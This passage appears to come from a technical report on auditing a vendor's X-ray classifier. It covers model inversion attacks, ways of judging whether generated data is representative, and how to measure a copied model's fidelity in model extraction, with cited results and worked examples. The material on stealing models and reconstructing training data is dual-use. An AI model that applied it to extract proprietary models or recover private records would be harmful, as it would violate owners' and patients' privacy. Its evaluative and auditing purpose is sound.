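| Target model, from simplest to most complex | Generated images that the substitute classified as intended | Digits that people recognised |
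|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 98% | 55% |
| Small fully connected network | 100% | 49% |
| Larger fully connected network | 100% | 28% |
| Convolutional network | 74% | 27% |
| Larger convolutional network | 100% | 21% |

For the last target, the substitute accepted every image, but people recognised only a fifth of them. Recognition also varied by digit. With the small fully connected network, everyone recognised the 3, but only one person in 13 recognised the 9. Aïvodji and colleagues found that the average of the generated images tended towards the average of the class, and that individual outputs did not converge on particular training images. When they inverted skin-colour classifiers trained on portraits of politicians, they got vague outlines of faces and clothes with no indication of skin colour.

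Outside data and white-box access made a large difference. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) used a GAN trained on faces of people who were not in the target's training data. It reports that this improved identification accuracy on a face recogniser by about 75% over earlier work. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the method still did better than earlier ones when the public photographs came from a different collection. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reported further gains in accuracy, realism and variety on faces and chest X-rays.

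Later work has questioned how to score such results. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) found that the classifiers researchers use for scoring often accept images that do not show the right person. *DiffMI* (2025), which uses a diffusion model, instead defends scoring by face recognisers that were not used in the search.

Both 2019 papers found that *differential privacy* gave little protection. It adds noise during training to limit any single record's effect on the model. The result makes sense if inversion recovers features that many records share. Zhang's group used a celebrity collection with about 20 photographs per person, so hiding the effect of one photograph would leave most of the evidence about that person's face.

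### Which conclusions the samples support

Samples are most useful for finding features the target responds to, because every sample comes with the target's output. If adding cloudiness to the lungs repeatedly raises the probability of pneumonia, the classifier is responding either to the cloudiness or to something the generator changed along with it. The staff can tell which by making the same change to real X-rays.

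The breathing tube would be a *shortcut*, a feature that helps predict the label without being a sign of the disease. Samples can reveal shortcuts, as the film reviews did, if the person looking at them knows which features should matter. But they don't show how common a shortcut was in the training data. Seeing a tube would multiply the odds of pneumonia by ten if 90% of the vendor's pneumonia patients and 9% of the others had tubes, but also if the figures were 30% and 3%.

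An obviously unreal sample can show that the target gives confident answers where it had no training data. The census exemplar with a doctorate may be an example, because its education code is 19 and the dataset's codes only run from 1 to 16. A random forest compares each feature with thresholds learned from real records, so it treats 19 exactly as it treats 16. A realistic sample doesn't show that the target was trained on similar data, because the realism may come entirely from the generator.

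Class frequencies in the training data are harder to infer. In an exemplar search, the user decides how many samples to make for each class, so their proportions don't show how common the classes were in training. The target's outputs depend on those frequencies, but other differences in the data can have the same effect. In the earlier one-feature example, the class means are 1 and −1 and the variance is 1. If class 1 makes up 10% of the records, the ideal classifier is $\sigma(2x-2.2)$. Two equally common classes with means of 2.1 and 0.1 and the same variance give the same classifier.

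Samples are unreliable for rare subgroups because a generated image of a child's chest could come from the generator's own training data, as with the diffusion models. To learn how the classifier handles children's X-rays, the hospital would do better to generate counterfactuals from X-rays of its own young patients.

A generated X-ray that resembles a particular patient's does not show that the patient's record was in the target's training set. The two may be similar because many chests look alike, or because the patient's X-ray was among the images that trained the generator. Membership tests instead examine how the target responds to the record itself, since an overfitted model tends to behave differently on inputs it has seen. Recovering individual training images from the weights, as Haim's team did, is stronger evidence, but Yu and Wang consider even the broader task of reconstructing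 a generator apparently intractable with black-box access.

The staff can conclude very little from what is missing from the samples. The retinal GAN trained without the target produced no diseased eyes, although the classifier could detect the disease and the real images included it. More samples would not have helped. If the hospital generated 1,000 independent images and none showed a child, it could be 95% confident that children make up less than 0.3% of the generator's output. But children might still make up one-third of the vendor's collection. The generator may be unable to produce images of them, the search may favour adults, or the classifier may be less confident about children.

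### Separating the model from the generator

To find out whether the breathing tubes come from the target or the generator, the staff can repeat the process with a different target:

1. They fix the generator's training data, the search settings and the random starting vectors.
2. They generate samples using the X-ray classifier and save them.
3. They repeat the run with an untrained network, whose weights are random, in place of the classifier.
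4. They repeat it again with a classifier trained for the same task on different data, in which tubes are equally common with and without pneumonia.
5. Someone who doesn't know which run produced each image counts the tubes.

Suppose 70 of 100 "pneumonia" samples from the first run show a tube. If 65 of 100 still show one with the untrained network, the generator is probably the source of most of the tubes. If only 10 show one with either replacement, the X-ray classifier is the more likely source. In methods such as StylEx, where the target helps to train the generator, each run must retrain the generator from scratch. Several runs with different random starts would show how much the count varies by chance.

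Replacing the target with an untrained network shows what the generator produces from a model with no information about X-rays. An untrained network often gives nearly equal probabilities to every class, so the search may never reach 95% confidence. Samples are therefore better compared after the same number of rounds than at the same confidence. A classifier trained on other data is a stricter comparison, because it also recognises pneumonia and differs from the target mainly in what it learned to associate with the disease.

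The randomised version has a precedent in work on *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that supposedly affect a model's output most. Singla and colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the data. They write that they used the study's test to validate their own method, but report no result from it.

They did, however, compare two smile classifiers. The first was trained on photographs in which everyone who smiled was male, and the second on photographs with an even mix of genders. A third network then labelled the generated images by gender.

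| Generated images | Biased classifier | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling: share male | 52% | 48% |
| Smiling: gender differs from the original | 12% | 7% |
| Not smiling: share male | 18% | 47% |
| Not smiling: gender differs from the original | 35% | 8% |

The difference is clear when the generator removes a smile, but small when it adds one. Someone who looked only at the smiling images could easily have missed the bias.

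People who saw one series at a time usually missed the bias. Online workers had to say whether a series changed only the smile or both smile and gender. The majority chose "smile and gender" in 12.5% of series for the biased classifier and in none for the balanced one. The paper reports 93.75% accuracy on this task, but it counts "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers, so the score would have been 100% if nobody had noticed the bias. The workers may have been answering carefully, because the gender did not change in most of the images. The bias is much easier to see by counting over many images and comparing two classifiers, but Singla and colleagues note that an unbiased classifier would not be available in practice.

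The hospital could train its own comparison classifier if it has enough labelled X-rays. That would help show whether the vendor's classifier responds to tubes, but tracing the response to the vendor's patients is harder. *Property inference* attempts this by training many models on data with and without some property, then training another classifier to tell the two groups of models apart. Aïvodji and colleagues describe how researchers used it to infer that the speakers in a speech recogniser's training data had a particular dialect. That required white-box access and data similar to the target's. If the hospital's X-rays differ from the vendor's in other ways, the comparison could pick up those differences instead.

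## Testing whether generated data is representative

A set of generated X-rays is representative if it has the same distribution as a stated reference population, such as the vendor's training images. Comparing the two directly requires images from that population. The vendor has these, so we first assume that its engineers run the tests.

### The Fréchet distance

The most widely used measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. The engineers pass both sets of images through the Inception network and record its features, usually 2,048 numbers per image. They then calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

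$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, this reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with mean 0.5 and the correct standard deviation has an FID of 0.25, and so does one with the correct mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first generator's values vary as much as the real ones but are shifted, while the second produces mostly values close to the mean. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, criticise FID for combining these two faults in one number.

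FID can also miss a fault completely. If the real data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator that outputs only −1 and 1, each half the time, gets a perfect score of 0 because its mean and standard deviation match. FID also depends on the features used to compute it. Inception was trained on everyday photographs, so a sign of lung disease may barely change its features, and the FID would then barely change either.

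### Measuring realism and variety separately

Newer evaluations use separate measures for the realism and variety of generated data. Researchers often call realism "fidelity", but in model extraction the same word describes a different property, the substitute model's agreement with its target.

Most of these measures draw a ball around each data point, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Write $B(x)$ for the ball around $x$, with $N$ real points $r_i$ and $M$ generated points $g_j$. Then

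$$\text{Precision}=\frac1M\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\Big[g_j\in\bigcup_i B(r_i)\Big], \qquad \text{Recall}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\Big[r_i\in\bigcup_j B(g_j)\Big]$$

$$\text{Density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j}\sum_i\mathbb{1}\big[g_j\in B(r_i)\big], \qquad \text{Coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } g_j\in B(r_i)\big]$$

Precision is the share of generated points that fall in at least one real ball, and recall is the share of real points that fall in at least one generated ball. Density counts how many real balls each generated point falls in. Coverage is the share of real balls that contain a generated point.

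A small example shows how they behave. Let the real patients be aged 5, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and let $k=1$.

| Generated ages | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54, 55, 56 | 100% | 0% | 2 | 40% |
| 20, 54, 55, 56 | 100% | 60% | 1.75 | 60% |

The child's nearest neighbour is 35 years older, so the child's ball reaches to age 40. The generated 20-year-old falls inside it and counts as realistic, although no real patient is between 5 and 40. The 20-year-old's own ball has a radius of 34 years and contains three real patients, so this one isolated sample raises recall from 0 to 60%.

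Naeem and colleagues designed density and coverage to be less sensitive to such outliers. Coverage uses only the balls around real points, and an outlier's ball adds at most $1/k$ to a generated point's density. But density can exceed 1, which makes it hard to interpret.

Coverage also depends on how many samples the engineers generate. With 100 real images, 100 images from a perfect generator and $k=5$, the expected coverage is about 97%. If they instead generate 10,000 images, of which 9,900 are noise, the 100 good ones still give a coverage of about 97%. Precision would be about 1%, so the fault is obvious only if they report both measures.

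None of these measures penalises copying. A generator that replayed the vendor's training images would get excellent scores on all of them.

### How reliable the measures are

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested twelve measures of this kind, six for realism and six for variety. They collected failures from earlier papers, added some of their own, and turned each into a simple experiment with artificial data. They used a program to check whether each measure passed. One test moves a normal distribution past an identical one. A good measure should rise to 1 when the two coincide and fall to 0 when they are far apart.

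All twelve measures rose and fell correctly on that test, but only four came close to 0 and 1 where they should have. Density met 18 of the 30 pass-or-fail criteria overall, more than any other measure. Coverage and a variant called recall cover were the best measures of variety, meeting 13 each.

Some of the failures would matter a great deal for the X-rays. No measure could reliably detect a large difference in one feature when many others matched. Räisä and colleagues suspect this is because the measures use ordinary distances. Two random points with 1,000 standard normal features are typically 44.7 apart, and shifting one feature by six standard deviations increases this only to 45.1. If a generator got the patients' ages badly wrong but everything else right, the error could go unnoticed.

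The measures also changed with the number of data points, and many still did so at around 10,000. Their scales were unreliable too. In 64 dimensions, one measure of realism scored perfect data at about 0.5, which indicated poor data in fewer dimensions. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the twelve measures can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

They consider three objections. The first is that toy data is unrealistic, and they reply that a measure which fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complex data. The second is that some tests may be irrelevant or flawed, and they reply that each measure fails too many tests for a few bad ones to explain the result. They accept the third, that an imperfect measure can still be useful, but argue that users must know which faults apply to their data. This seems right. A measure that misses differences in a single feature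 might still rank two generators correctly, but it could not show that the better one's data included the right share of children.

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) introduces two measures in response. Clipped Density limits how much any one sample can contribute and shrinks every unusually large ball to the median radius. In the age example, the child's ball would then end at 15, and the 20-year-old would no longer count as realistic. Clipped Coverage similarly limits contributions and corrects the score for the number of samples.

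They also calibrated both measures by replacing a growing share of CIFAR-10 photographs with noise. The scores fell in proportion, so a mix of 40% real photographs and 60% noise would score 0.4. The best CIFAR-10 generators scored only about 0.4. This does not mean that 60% of their images were bad, because few generators fail by mixing perfect images with pure noise.

On the 2025 benchmark, Clipped Coverage met 14 of the 30 criteria, one more than the best earlier measures of variety. Salvy and colleagues dispute some of the failures, including two tests where it scored 0.947 and 0.941 for identical distributions and the pass mark was 0.95. Even if all their objections were accepted, Clipped Coverage would still fail at least 12 criteria, including the test where the distributions differ in only one of many features.

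Another of their experiments resembles the problem of missing children. They added photographs of trucks to the real set but not to the generated one, and Clipped Coverage fell. They report that it fell even when trucks made up 0.00125% of the real set, but that would be a quarter of one photograph in a set of about 20,000. Based on their other figures, the share was probably 0.125%, or 25 trucks. The score should then fall by well under one percentage point, while scores can vary by nearly a point between samples even with 50,000 images. The researchers could see the fall because they had the score without trucks for comparison, which a user with a single score would lack.

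### Training a classifier to find the difference

The engineers could instead train a new classifier to tell real images from generated ones. This is a *classifier two-sample test*, one of many methods surveyed in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018). They would mix equal numbers of each, split the mixture at random into a training set and a test set, train the classifier on the training set and measure its accuracy on the test set.

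If the two distributions are identical, the accuracy should be 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ test images. With 1,000 test images this is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 53% is good evidence of a difference. The highest accuracy that any classifier could reach is

$$\text{Accuracy}^* = \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of images. Applied to the three generators from the Fréchet example, the formula gives:

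| Generated values | Fréchet distance | Best possible classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | 66% |
| Only −1 and 1 | 0 | 100% |

The test perfectly separates the real data from the samples of the generator with two outputs, although their Fréchet distance is zero. But the classifier's accuracy does not show what kind of difference it found. A GAN may leave a faint pixel pattern that identifies every image as generated but is irrelevant to diagnosis. An accuracy of 50% may only mean that the classifier was too weak to detect a difference.

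A classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones can also fail to reveal that a rare group is missing. If 1% of the vendor's X-rays show children, and the generator produces no images of children but is otherwise perfect, even an ideal classifier would be only 50.5% accurate. With that classifier, the engineers would still need about 27,000 test images for a 50% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

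### Training on generated images and testing on real ones

A more practical test is to train a classifier on generated images and measure its accuracy on real ones. The drop in accuracy relative to a classifier trained on real images shows how much useful information the generated set lacks.

Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *This Dataset Does Not Exist*, ran this test with BigGAN, a generator known for its realistic images. They used ten ImageNet classes and 13,000 training images. The classifier trained on real photographs was 88.4% accurate, compared with 70.6% for the one trained on generated images. They also cite an earlier experiment by Ravuri and Vinyals, in which accuracy dropped by 27.9% on the full set of 1,000 classes, despite BigGAN's outstanding FID.

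Besnier and colleagues suspected that random BigGAN samples were less varied than real photographs, and tried three remedies. Replacing half the images with new ones in every round of training raised the classifier's accuracy to 78.6%. Searching for images that were hard for the classifier raised it to 73.6%. Adjusting some of the classifier's internal averages using unlabelled real photographs raised it to 76.4%. Combining all three raised it to 85.6%.

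Training ten times longer with new images and adjusted averages gave 88.8% accuracy on the 500 test images, only two more correct answers than the classifier trained on real photographs.

The same generator therefore lowered accuracy by nearly 18 points or not at all, depending on how the researchers used it. The test measures the training procedure as well as the generator. It also covers only what the classifier needs for its task. If healthy lungs look the same in boys and girls, and so do diseased lungs, a generator could leave out all the girls without lowering the accuracy.

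High accuracy also doesn't show that the images are realistic, since Lyu's group trained accurate substitute models for CIFAR-10 on images with a very poor FID. BigGAN's images had an excellent FID but led to a large loss of accuracy. The two experiments used different classes and sources of labels, but they show that accuracy and FID can't replace each other.

### Estimating the number of distinct outputs

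One useful test requires almost no reference data. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over 50%, although there are 365 possible days. In general, if a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, the probability of at least one duplicate among $s$ samples is about

$$1-e^{-s^2/2N}$$

Duplicates therefore become likely once $s$ is close to $\sqrt N$. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used this to detect mode collapse:

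1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If about half of them contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly $s^2$ distinct outputs.

The test looks for near-duplicates within a batch of generated images, since two images almost never match in every pixel. For two GANs trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, batches of about 400 images were enough to find near-duplicates. This implies that each GAN produces at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the number of training photographs. A third GAN, ALI, needed batches of about 1,000, which implies about a million faces.

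On CIFAR-10, the batch size needed to find duplicates depended on the class. It was 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but only 50 for cars and frogs, so the generator could produce only about 2,500 distinct cars. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so the GANs had not just memorised a few of them. In a rough experiment, variety grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator but eventually levelled off.

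These are old GANs. In 2025, Salvy and colleagues compared GANs with diffusion models and found that the diffusion models consistently did better, but Salvy and colleagues did not use the birthday test.

The test can also underestimate the number of distinct outputs. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing a duplicate. The estimate would then be a few hundred distinct outputs, although the true number is unlimited. Arora and Zhang argue that such a generator is faulty anyway.

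A more serious problem for data-free methods is that people must be able to recognise duplicates. Arora and Zhang could not get clear results from blurry or noisy images. X-rays are similarly difficult, because those of two different patients may look the same to anyone but a radiologist.

The hospital could run this test without the vendor's help. Frequent duplicates would show that the generator lacks variety, but their absence would not show that the images are representative, because a generator that produced endless different pictures of noise would also produce no duplicates.

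### Why the target's confidence is not evidence

If the target classifies the generated images confidently, that shows only that the generator's training worked, because the same classifier guided that training. Confidence is still the obvious check when the vendor's images are unavailable, and Addepalli and colleagues describe the basic data-free design in these terms, as a generator whose images the classifier validates.

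Uniformly high confidence on the generated images can be evidence that they are unrepresentative, because a representative set of X-rays would include borderline cases like those Patir's 70% filter removes.

### Checking the images with a second classifier

Model inversion researchers have long used a second classifier to avoid this circularity. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020), for example, scored reconstructed faces with an *evaluation classifier* that had a different architecture from the target, and counted a reconstruction as successful if this classifier recognised the intended person. The paper computed the FID only on the successful images, so the FID left out the failures and depended on the same classifier's judgement.

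The hospital could not copy this procedure, because the researchers had fine-tuned the evaluation classifier on the target's own training data. The procedure is also unreliable. The 2025 study *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* re-examined 27 published set-ups. Its researchers showed Gemini 2.0, a Google model that accepts images and text, each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the person, and asked whether they showed the same individual. For one set-up with dogs, they asked about the breed instead.

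The table gives five of the results. The last two columns show how often the evaluation classifier accepted images that Gemini had judged wrong or right.

| Attack, and source of the generator's training images | Success according to the evaluation classifier | Success according to Gemini | Wrong images accepted | Right images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, portrait photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% | 94.6% |
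| IFGMI, faces in artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 90.9% |
| PLGMI, other celebrities | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| KEDMI, portrait photographs | 42.5% | 38.1% | 41.3% | 44.3% |
| PPA, animal photographs (dog breeds) | 82.0% | 74.6% | 61.1% | 89.1% |

The evaluation classifier's *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong images it accepted, ranged from 41% to 99% in the 23 set-ups without a defence and from 15% to 41% in the four where the target had one. In several set-ups, the classifier accepted wrong images almost as often as right ones, so its decisions gave almost no information about whether an image showed the right person.

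An evaluation classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still misjudge generated images. Three such classifiers had false-positive rates below 1% on ordinary photographs of the wrong people, but 74% to 98% on wrong images that an attack had generated. The researchers attribute this to *adversarial transfer*. An image optimised to get a particular label from one classifier often gets the same label from another trained on the same task and data, even if their architectures differ.

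Gemini also makes mistakes, so the exact rates are uncertain. Four people judged 300 reconstructions, and at least three of them agreed on 215. Measured against those 215 judgements, the evaluation classifier's false-positive rate was 43.7% and Gemini's was 15.1%, although another table in the paper gives 22.9% for Gemini. The classifier's rate is near the bottom of the range found when Gemini was the judge, but an evaluator that accepts over two-fifths of failed reconstructions is still of little use.

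For the hospital, a substitute trained on the target's outputs would be even less reliable for checking whether generated data is representative, as the GAMIN experiments, in which most digits were unrecognisable, suggest. An independent check should use a model trained on different data for a different task, as Gemini was. Even with Gemini, the check required real photographs for comparison.

### What the hospital could do instead

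The best way to test the generated images is to compare them with a small random sample of the vendor's images. If 12 of 100 real X-rays show children, the staff can reject a generator whose X-rays show children only 1% of the time. Counting simple properties like this is more reliable than computing density or coverage, which can depend heavily on sample size.

Subtler differences would often go undetected. Suppose the staff ran a classifier two-sample test with 100 generated images and trained the classifier on half of each set. The generator whose mean is off by half a standard deviation would escape detection about 40% of the time, even with the best possible classifier. The approach assumes that the vendor draws the sample at random rather than picking its clearest images. The staff must also keep the vendor's images out of the generator's training, or the test becomes circular again.

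The staff can use published summary statistics to detect a generator that produces patients with the wrong average age or mix of sexes, provided that the statistics describe the target's training data and the staff can measure the same properties in the generated images. But a match is only weak evidence that the generated data is representative. If the vendor reports an average age of 60 and equal numbers of men and women, a generator that made every man 50 and every woman 70 would match both figures. And if the staff used the statistics to generate the data, as in the TEMPEST method for tables, a match shows only that they followed the method.

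A radiologist could check the generated X-rays for impossible anatomy. The fairest way is to mix them with real X-rays from the hospital and ask the radiologist to tell them apart without seeing the target model's outputs. This assumes that the important faults are visible, and it tests whether the images are realistic, not whether they show the right mix of patients. A thousand convincing X-rays of adults would pass even if the real data included children. Judgements can also vary between people. In the inversion study, fewer than three of four people agreed on 85 of the 300 images.

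The last option is to rehearse the method on a similar classifier whose training data is public. The staff generate images with exactly the same method and compare them with that data using the measures above. Of the four options, only this one tests the whole method against a complete reference. It assumes that the method will make similar errors on this classifier and the vendor's.

That assumption can fail even when the two classifiers are identical. In the one-feature example, datasets with class means of ±1 and ±4 led to the same classifier. A generator that depends only on the classifier's outputs would produce the same samples for both. Even if a test showed that these samples matched the first dataset perfectly, they would still misrepresent the second.

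To test for this, the staff could train three classifiers on public X-rays, with children making up 0%, 10% and 30% of the images, and run the method on each. If the share of children among the generated images stays at 5% for all three, the method cannot measure that share, and the staff should ignore its result for the vendor's classifier. If the share rises with the true figure, they have a rough scale for reading the vendor's result, as long as the vendor's data does not differ in some other way that also changes the share of children among the generated images.

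## Measuring how well the copy matches the model

The hospital can measure the fidelity of a substitute trained on its generated X-rays even if it can't establish that those X-rays are representative. Fidelity depends on the inputs as well as the models, so a figure of 95% means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on.

### What counts as a match

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish four goals for a copy, from hardest to easiest:

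- *Exact extraction* reproduces the target's architecture and every weight. Answers alone can't achieve this for ReLU networks. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a neuron and halving its outgoing weights, for example, leaves every output unchanged.
- *Functionally equivalent extraction* produces a copy that gives the same output as the target on every possible input.
- *Fidelity extraction* matches the target as often as possible on inputs from a stated distribution.
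- *Task accuracy extraction* gives the true label as often as possible, whether or not the copy repeats the target's mistakes.

For a target $f$, a copy $\hat f$ and a distribution of inputs $D$, fidelity is therefore

$$F_D = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)=f(x)\big]$$

The paper's abstract describes fidelity more loosely, as agreement "on any input". Only a functionally equivalent copy is sure to have perfect fidelity for every choice of $D$.

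Testing a copy on sampled inputs can't confirm that it is functionally equivalent to the model. Jagielski and colleagues describe two-layer networks, $3k$ neurons wide, that return zero on all but a fraction $p^{-k}$ of inputs, where $p$ is the number of values each feature can take. With $k=10$ and 256 brightness levels, a network of 30 neurons could return zero on all but about one image in $10^{24}$. A copy that always returned zero would almost certainly match it on any random sample small enough to test. Even with the weights of both networks, deciding whether they are equivalent is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

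### Moving one threshold

The one-feature classifier $\sigma(2x)$, which predicts class 1 when $x$ is above 0, shows how much the choice of $D$ matters. Suppose the hospital keeps only generated records that the target labels with at least 70% confidence, as Patir's group did. Every remaining record is below −0.42 or above 0.42. A copy with its threshold anywhere between those values agrees with the target on every remaining record, so its fidelity is 100%.

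A decision tree could easily have a badly placed threshold, because it typically puts the threshold midway between the closest records on either side. If those records were at −0.42 and 1.2, the threshold would be 0.39.

A copy with its threshold at 0.42 disagrees with the target whenever $x$ lies between 0 and 0.42. The table gives the copy's fidelity on several sets of inputs. In the rows for real records, the two classes are equally common and normally distributed.

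| Test inputs | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Generated records that pass the 70% filter | 100% |
| Numbers drawn uniformly from −100 to 100 | 99.8% |
| Real records, class means ±4, variance 4 | 99% |
| Real records, class means ±1, variance 1 | 90% |
| Real records, class means ±0.25, variance 0.25 | 73% |
| Numbers drawn uniformly from −0.42 to 0.42 | 50% |

The target and the copy are the same in every row. As an earlier section showed, all three real datasets lead to the same ideal classifier, so the hospital can't tell from the target's answers whether the copy's fidelity on the vendor's patients is 73% or 99%.

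Zhao and colleagues write that fidelity captures how precisely a copy replicates the target's decision boundaries. That is true only if the test inputs include enough cases near those boundaries, and the 70% filter removes these cases.

Accuracy would barely reveal the problem, because on real records with class means of ±1, the target is 84% accurate and the copy is 82% accurate. But if class 1 is pneumonia, the target misses 16% of the pneumonia cases and the copy misses 28%.

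### Real, random and difficult inputs

Jagielski's group found a similar spread in neural networks. They trained a target on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of clothing pictures, and trained copies on the target's answers. They varied the random starting weights and the order of the training images, and tested the copies on three sets of inputs. One set contained adversarial images, which were test pictures altered by at most a tenth of the brightness range per pixel to mislead the target.

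| Test inputs | Fidelity, same random choices as the target | Fidelity, different random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial pictures | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Uniform random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

These copies were trained on the target's own training inputs. They still gave a different answer from the target on about 40% of random images, because the training data didn't determine how a network should respond to such images. Even perfectly representative data therefore doesn't guarantee that a copy will match the target on every input.

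Random inputs can be an easy or a hard test of fidelity. In the threshold example, uniform random numbers gave almost perfect fidelity because nearly all numbers between −100 and 100 are far from the boundary, and both models classify them correctly. Here, ordinary test pictures gave the highest fidelity. Random images are very different from anything the networks learned from, so the boundaries among them can fall almost anywhere.

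Later studies found gaps of different sizes. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) copied random forests trained on tabular data. It measured fidelity on uniform random records and on test data, and the two figures were often close. This may be because tables have far fewer features than images, so random records cover more of the regions that matter.

*StolenLoRA* (2025) studied image classifiers made by adding a small set of trained weights to a large pre-trained network. It trained a near-perfect copy of the target classifier on the target's own data. The copy's predictions stayed close to the target's on held-out test images but diverged on unrelated pictures from the web. The paper attributes this divergence to the two models being built on different pre-trained networks.

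By 2026, some researchers were reporting the two figures separately. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) tests agreement on 10,000 test inputs and on 4,000 uniform random ones. One of its targets gives partly random answers, so even a perfect copy couldn't always match it. The study therefore sends each test input to this target 25 times and records how often the most common answer appears. If that answer appears 90% of the time on average, a fidelity of 88% is close to the best any copy could achieve.

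Deliberately difficult inputs are useful for finding disagreements but not for estimating how common they are. A generator trained to make the target and the substitute disagree might produce 1,000 X-rays that the two models classify differently, so fidelity on that set would be zero. The staff could examine those images for a pattern, but they couldn't use that score to estimate how often the models disagree on patients' X-rays.

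### Agreement on the target's mistakes

An earlier table gave the share of a network's mistakes that TREPAN's trees repeated. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) similarly measures agreement separately on inputs that the target gets right and wrong. If the target has accuracy $A$, the copy has fidelity $F$, and both models are correct on a share $J$ of the inputs, then

$$\text{agreement when the target is right}=\frac{J}{A}, \qquad \text{agreement when the target is wrong}=\frac{F-J}{1-A}$$

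If the class means are ±1, the copy with its threshold at 0.42 agrees with the target on 93% of the records the target gets right and 74% of those it gets wrong.

The study found that copies differ mainly on inputs the target gets wrong, and that more accurate targets lead to higher fidelity. A more accurate target makes fewer mistakes for a copy to learn, so higher fidelity doesn't necessarily mean the copying method is better.

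Jagielski and colleagues put the base accuracy in the Fashion-MNIST experiment at 90%. If the copies were about as accurate, a fidelity of 93.4% means they repeated between one-third and two-thirds of the target's mistakes. The hospital could calculate the same figures for its own patients, but it would need confirmed diagnoses as well as X-rays.

Copies with equally high fidelity can also disagree with each other. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines the *Rashomon set* around a copy, the set of models that perform about equally well, and generates its members by randomly switching off parts of the copied network. On PneumoniaMNIST, a benchmark of small chest X-rays, the copy agreed strongly with its target, but predictions for individual images varied substantially within the set. The prediction for a particular patient can therefore be uncertain even when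 average agreement with the target is high.

### Good copies from unrepresentative data

As Lyu's group found with CIFAR-10, an accurate copy can come from very unrealistic images. The experiments by Truong and colleagues with different query data, some of which appeared near the start, show that it can also come from unrelated photographs. They limited each real dataset to 50,000 different images and reported these accuracies:

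| Data sent to the target | CIFAR-10 target, 95.5% accurate | House-number target, 96.2% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own training data | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 93.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | (own data) | 96.0% |
| House numbers | 66.6% | (own data) |
| House numbers from only five of the ten classes | – | 96.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

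A copy trained on photographs of animals and vehicles classified house numbers almost as well as the target did, and so did a copy trained on house numbers with half the classes missing. The accuracies alone (96.0%, 96.1% and 96.3%) do not show which copy was trained on the target's own training data.

Given the two accuracies, the copy trained on noise must agree with the target on at least 80.3% of real house numbers, so training on images that contain no objects can produce a fairly faithful copy.

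A poor result is more informative, because if a substitute with enough capacity and training still matches the target badly on real images, the query data probably lacks something important. On the CIFAR-10 target, a substitute trained on noise scored 10.0%, the same as guessing.

Truong's group suggested that reading house numbers is an easier task, and other work is consistent with that explanation. Oliynyk and colleagues report that attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits generally do better than attacks on more complex benchmarks, and that one noise-based method worked on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10.

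However, the explanation is hard to test without a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on copying. The two targets had almost the same accuracy, so accuracy would not have predicted the difference. The difference could also come from how the targets respond to noise. If one gives varied answers to noise and the other nearly always gives the same answer, a copy can learn much more from the first, however difficult the task is. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

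The researchers also blended each CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number or handwritten digit. The copy's accuracy fell as the unrelated image made up more of the blend. This drop is better evidence that similarity to the training data matters for the CIFAR-10 target, because the target stayed the same. But the hospital couldn't tell in advance whether its X-ray classifier would behave like the CIFAR-10 target or the house-number target.

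### Deciding when to stop training

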